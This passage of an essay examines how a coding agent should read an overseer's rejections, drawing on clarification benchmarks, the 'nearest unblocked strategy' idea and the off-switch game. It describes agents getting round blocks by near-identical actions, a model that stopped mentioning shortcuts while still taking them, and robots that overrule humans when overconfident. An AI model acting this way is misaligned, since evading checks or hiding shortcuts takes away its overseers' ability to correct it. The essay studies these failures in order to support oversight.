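An agent that acts on the most likely reason gets more done, but it can learn only from the mistakes the overseer catches. If the overseer reviews 10% of actions and never misses a bad one among them, an average of nine bad actions will go through before the first rejection. If the overseer reviews the same share but detects only 13.6% of the bad actions, as the testers did, the average will be more than 70. TellOnce takes a similar risk when it leaves an unclear rule inactive.

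Asking avoids both problems but takes up the overseer's time. Let *p* be the probability that an action is unacceptable, V the benefit if it is acceptable, L the loss if it isn't, and *q* the cost of a question. If the overseer answers correctly, the expected values are:

- go ahead: (1 − p)V − pL
- leave it: 0
- ask first: (1 − p)V − q

Asking is best when *q*, the burden of a question on the overseer, is smaller than both pL, the expected harm it could prevent, and (1 − p)V, the expected value of the work it could allow. Suppose, as after the backup edit, that one of eight equally likely candidates forbids deleting a private file, so *p* is 1/8. Suppose also that a question takes two minutes of the overseer's time.

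| Minutes saved if acceptable | Minutes lost if not | Go ahead | Leave it | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | −4.0 | 0 | **1.5** |
| 4 | 8 | **2.5** | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 60 | −6.6 | **0** | −1.1 |

The same uncertainty about the reason leads to three different decisions, so a fixed rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" will often be wrong.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to language-model assistants. On household planning tasks, its method satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking one-fifth as many questions. The method also considers acting first and letting the user make corrections afterwards. When corrections took little effort, it often calculated that asking wasn't worthwhile. Rejections can therefore be a sensible way for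 an agent to learn, as long as its actions are easy to undo and the overseer checks them.

A question is also pointless if the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. *CONTRA* (2026) criticizes an earlier system for generating many unnecessary questions by creating them wherever its candidate programs behaved differently. *CONTRA* instead selects questions whose answers affect the code the agent should write.

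How disruptive a question is also depends on what else the overseer is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person who supervises several tasks at once. An agent that searches for an answer itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks, but each failed search makes the next one less promising. Asking straight away becomes more attractive if the agent has other work to do while it waits for a reply.

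### How well agents ask

Claude Code rarely stopped to ask questions in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, and experiments suggest that agents also have trouble recognizing when they should. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a task might ask about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could get the missing information only by asking a simulated human for it.

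With full information, four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5% to 39%. On programming tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, asked about 61% of the gaps in those tasks but only 35% of the gaps in the programming tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14% of the gaps in the database tasks and 24% of those in the programming tasks.

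The drop in solved tasks makes the agents' questioning look worse than it was, because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. Stronger models have also come out since. But the gaps were hard to see in advance. When Claude could read the database tasks but not explore the databases, it asked about only 11% of the gaps, so an agent can't ask all its questions at the start.

The agent also has to ask its questions early enough. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* that clarifying the goal of a long task lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work. Clarifying which inputs to use stayed valuable until about halfway. After that, asking for any kind of clarification left the agent worse off than never asking.

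Training can help agents ask for clarification. A 32-billion-parameter model that Trinh and colleagues rewarded for asking relevant questions got better at both asking questions and solving tasks, and the gains carried over between databases and programming. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in 84% of all cases. More reasoning alone may not help, since *Rational Clarification* found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they reasoned more.

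The results most relevant to rejections concern missing prohibitions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 48 tasks with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. They left out the goal, the context or the constraints, or made them vague. Agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks with three harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth, so the harness can greatly affect how often agents ask.

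When the constraints were missing, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but respected all the constraints in only 4.7% of runs. Huang and colleagues estimated that compliance would have risen only to 9.4% if every agent that asked had received complete information. Rejections reveal an overseer's unstated rules, and better questioning can't fully replace such corrections. An agent that lacks a goal usually gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but it can finish the job without noticing that it broke a rule nobody told it about.

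### The nearest option not yet forbidden

An agent can respond to a rejection by ruling out only the exact action that was rejected. Suppose the overseer rejects overwriting the shared settings file, and the agent learns only not to overwrite it. It is still trying to remove the old entries, so it deletes the file and creates a new one with the same name. After another rejection, it empties the file and refills it line by line.

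The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this pattern "nearest unblocked strategy", and the Arbital page of that name gives an extreme example. Programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it starts planning to give them heroin. They add a penalty for that, so it considers cocaine, and then a new drug that isn't on the prohibited list. They penalize giving people any drugs, and it plans to pay humans to give them instead. After each fix, the AI seems well behaved until it becomes capable enough to find the next option. Eventually it is too capable for the programmers to change it.

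According to the article, we should expect this when the agent searches for ways to reach a goal, the world offers too many similar options for anyone to list, and the designers can't fully define what they want. The number of options is a major reason patching can go on indefinitely, because each new option can differ from the last in some way the agent's four features don't cover. If those features were all that mattered, each further rejection would remove at least one condition from the agent's narrowest rule, so it would need at most four more rejections.

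Arbital suggests having the agent work only within approved kinds of action, which has the same drawbacks as acting only where every candidate agrees. A commenter on the article objects that nobody sensible would build an AI that maximizes a goal minus a list of penalties, since the design would fail for many other reasons. Yudkowsky argues that other designs will probably end up searching for the best option too.

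A mild version can occur in current agents even if they aren't relentless maximizers. In Google's small training run, penalizing the model's written reasoning made it stop mentioning its shortcuts, but it kept taking them. When Claude Code's automated checks block an action, the agent normally looks for another route, which is useful if that route avoids the harm but dangerous if it only avoids the check. The agent can reduce this risk by comparing what the new route would do with what the blocked action would have done. If deleting and recreating the file would destroy the same settings, the original rejection probably covers that too.

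### When the agent is too sure of the reason

The opposite mistake is to trust an explanation so much that new rejections no longer count. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that the overseer objects only to missing backups, and the overseer rejects a command that has one. An overseer with that reason would mistakenly reject such a command 5% of the time, and an overseer with some other reason would reject it 90% of the time. The agent's confidence in its explanation falls to 73%, so it still thinks the rejection was probably a mistake. After a second such rejection, its confidence falls to 13%.

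An agent that starts out 99.99% sure needs four rejections before its confidence drops below 50%. One that starts out completely sure will never change its mind and will attribute every rejection to the overseer's carelessness.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed how this kind of certainty can remove an agent's reason to accept being stopped. In their model, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but may not know what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, in which case the human can allow the action or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

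Δ = min(E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0))

where E is an average and P a probability. This is the earlier calculation for asking, without the cost of the question. With a 7/8 chance of saving four minutes and a 1/8 chance of losing 60, Δ is the smaller of 3.5 and 7.5. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and if the human might decide wrongly, it expects to lose by it.

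Suppose the human decides wrongly 10% of the time. With the same 1/8 chance of harm, the robot expects to gain 2.4 minutes by waiting and to lose 4 by acting immediately. But once it estimates the chance of harm at below about 0.7%, it expects to do better by acting without waiting, even though the human is just as reliable as before. If that low estimate comes from a wrong explanation of earlier rejections, the robot will ignore the human in the cases where it needs correcting.

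### Should every rejection be binding?

The best argument against always obeying is that people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't give the child an off switch. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version of this argument in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), for a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the person wants. If the person doesn't always give the best order, a robot that acts on the best inference can do better on average than one that always obeys.

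That proof assumes the robot's model of the person is right. When Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about, it disobeyed more than it should have and sometimes did worse than an obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. For a coding agent, this suggests that considering too many possible reasons is safer than ruling one out too soon.

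They also tested a way for the robot to check its model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and records whether its model, given each order, would have led it to the same action. If the model's results often differ from the orders, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped the robot when features were missing from its model and did little harm when they weren't. A coding agent could likewise treat rejections it can't explain as a sign that it doesn't understand the overseer well enough to overrule them.

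Obeying a rejection is also usually less risky than obeying an order, because an order makes the agent do one particular thing, which may be harmful, while a rejection rules out one thing and leaves the rest open. If the overseer misclicked, the agent can point this out and lose a few minutes. If the agent goes ahead and is wrong, the settings may be gone. There are exceptions, such as when stopping a command midway would leave a database half converted, and a child's rejection shouldn't count for as much as the owner's. But for most of a coding agent's work, there is a strong case for treating a rejection as binding, even when the agent thinks it knows the reason and thinks that reason doesn't apply.

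The rejection only has to restrict the agent's actions. The agent can still believe the overseer made a mistake, say so, and ask them to reconsider. But it has to infer what else the rejection covers, because a rejection that covered only the exact command would allow the agent to delete and recreate the file. Until the overseer says otherwise, the agent should hold off on anything that would have much the same effect.
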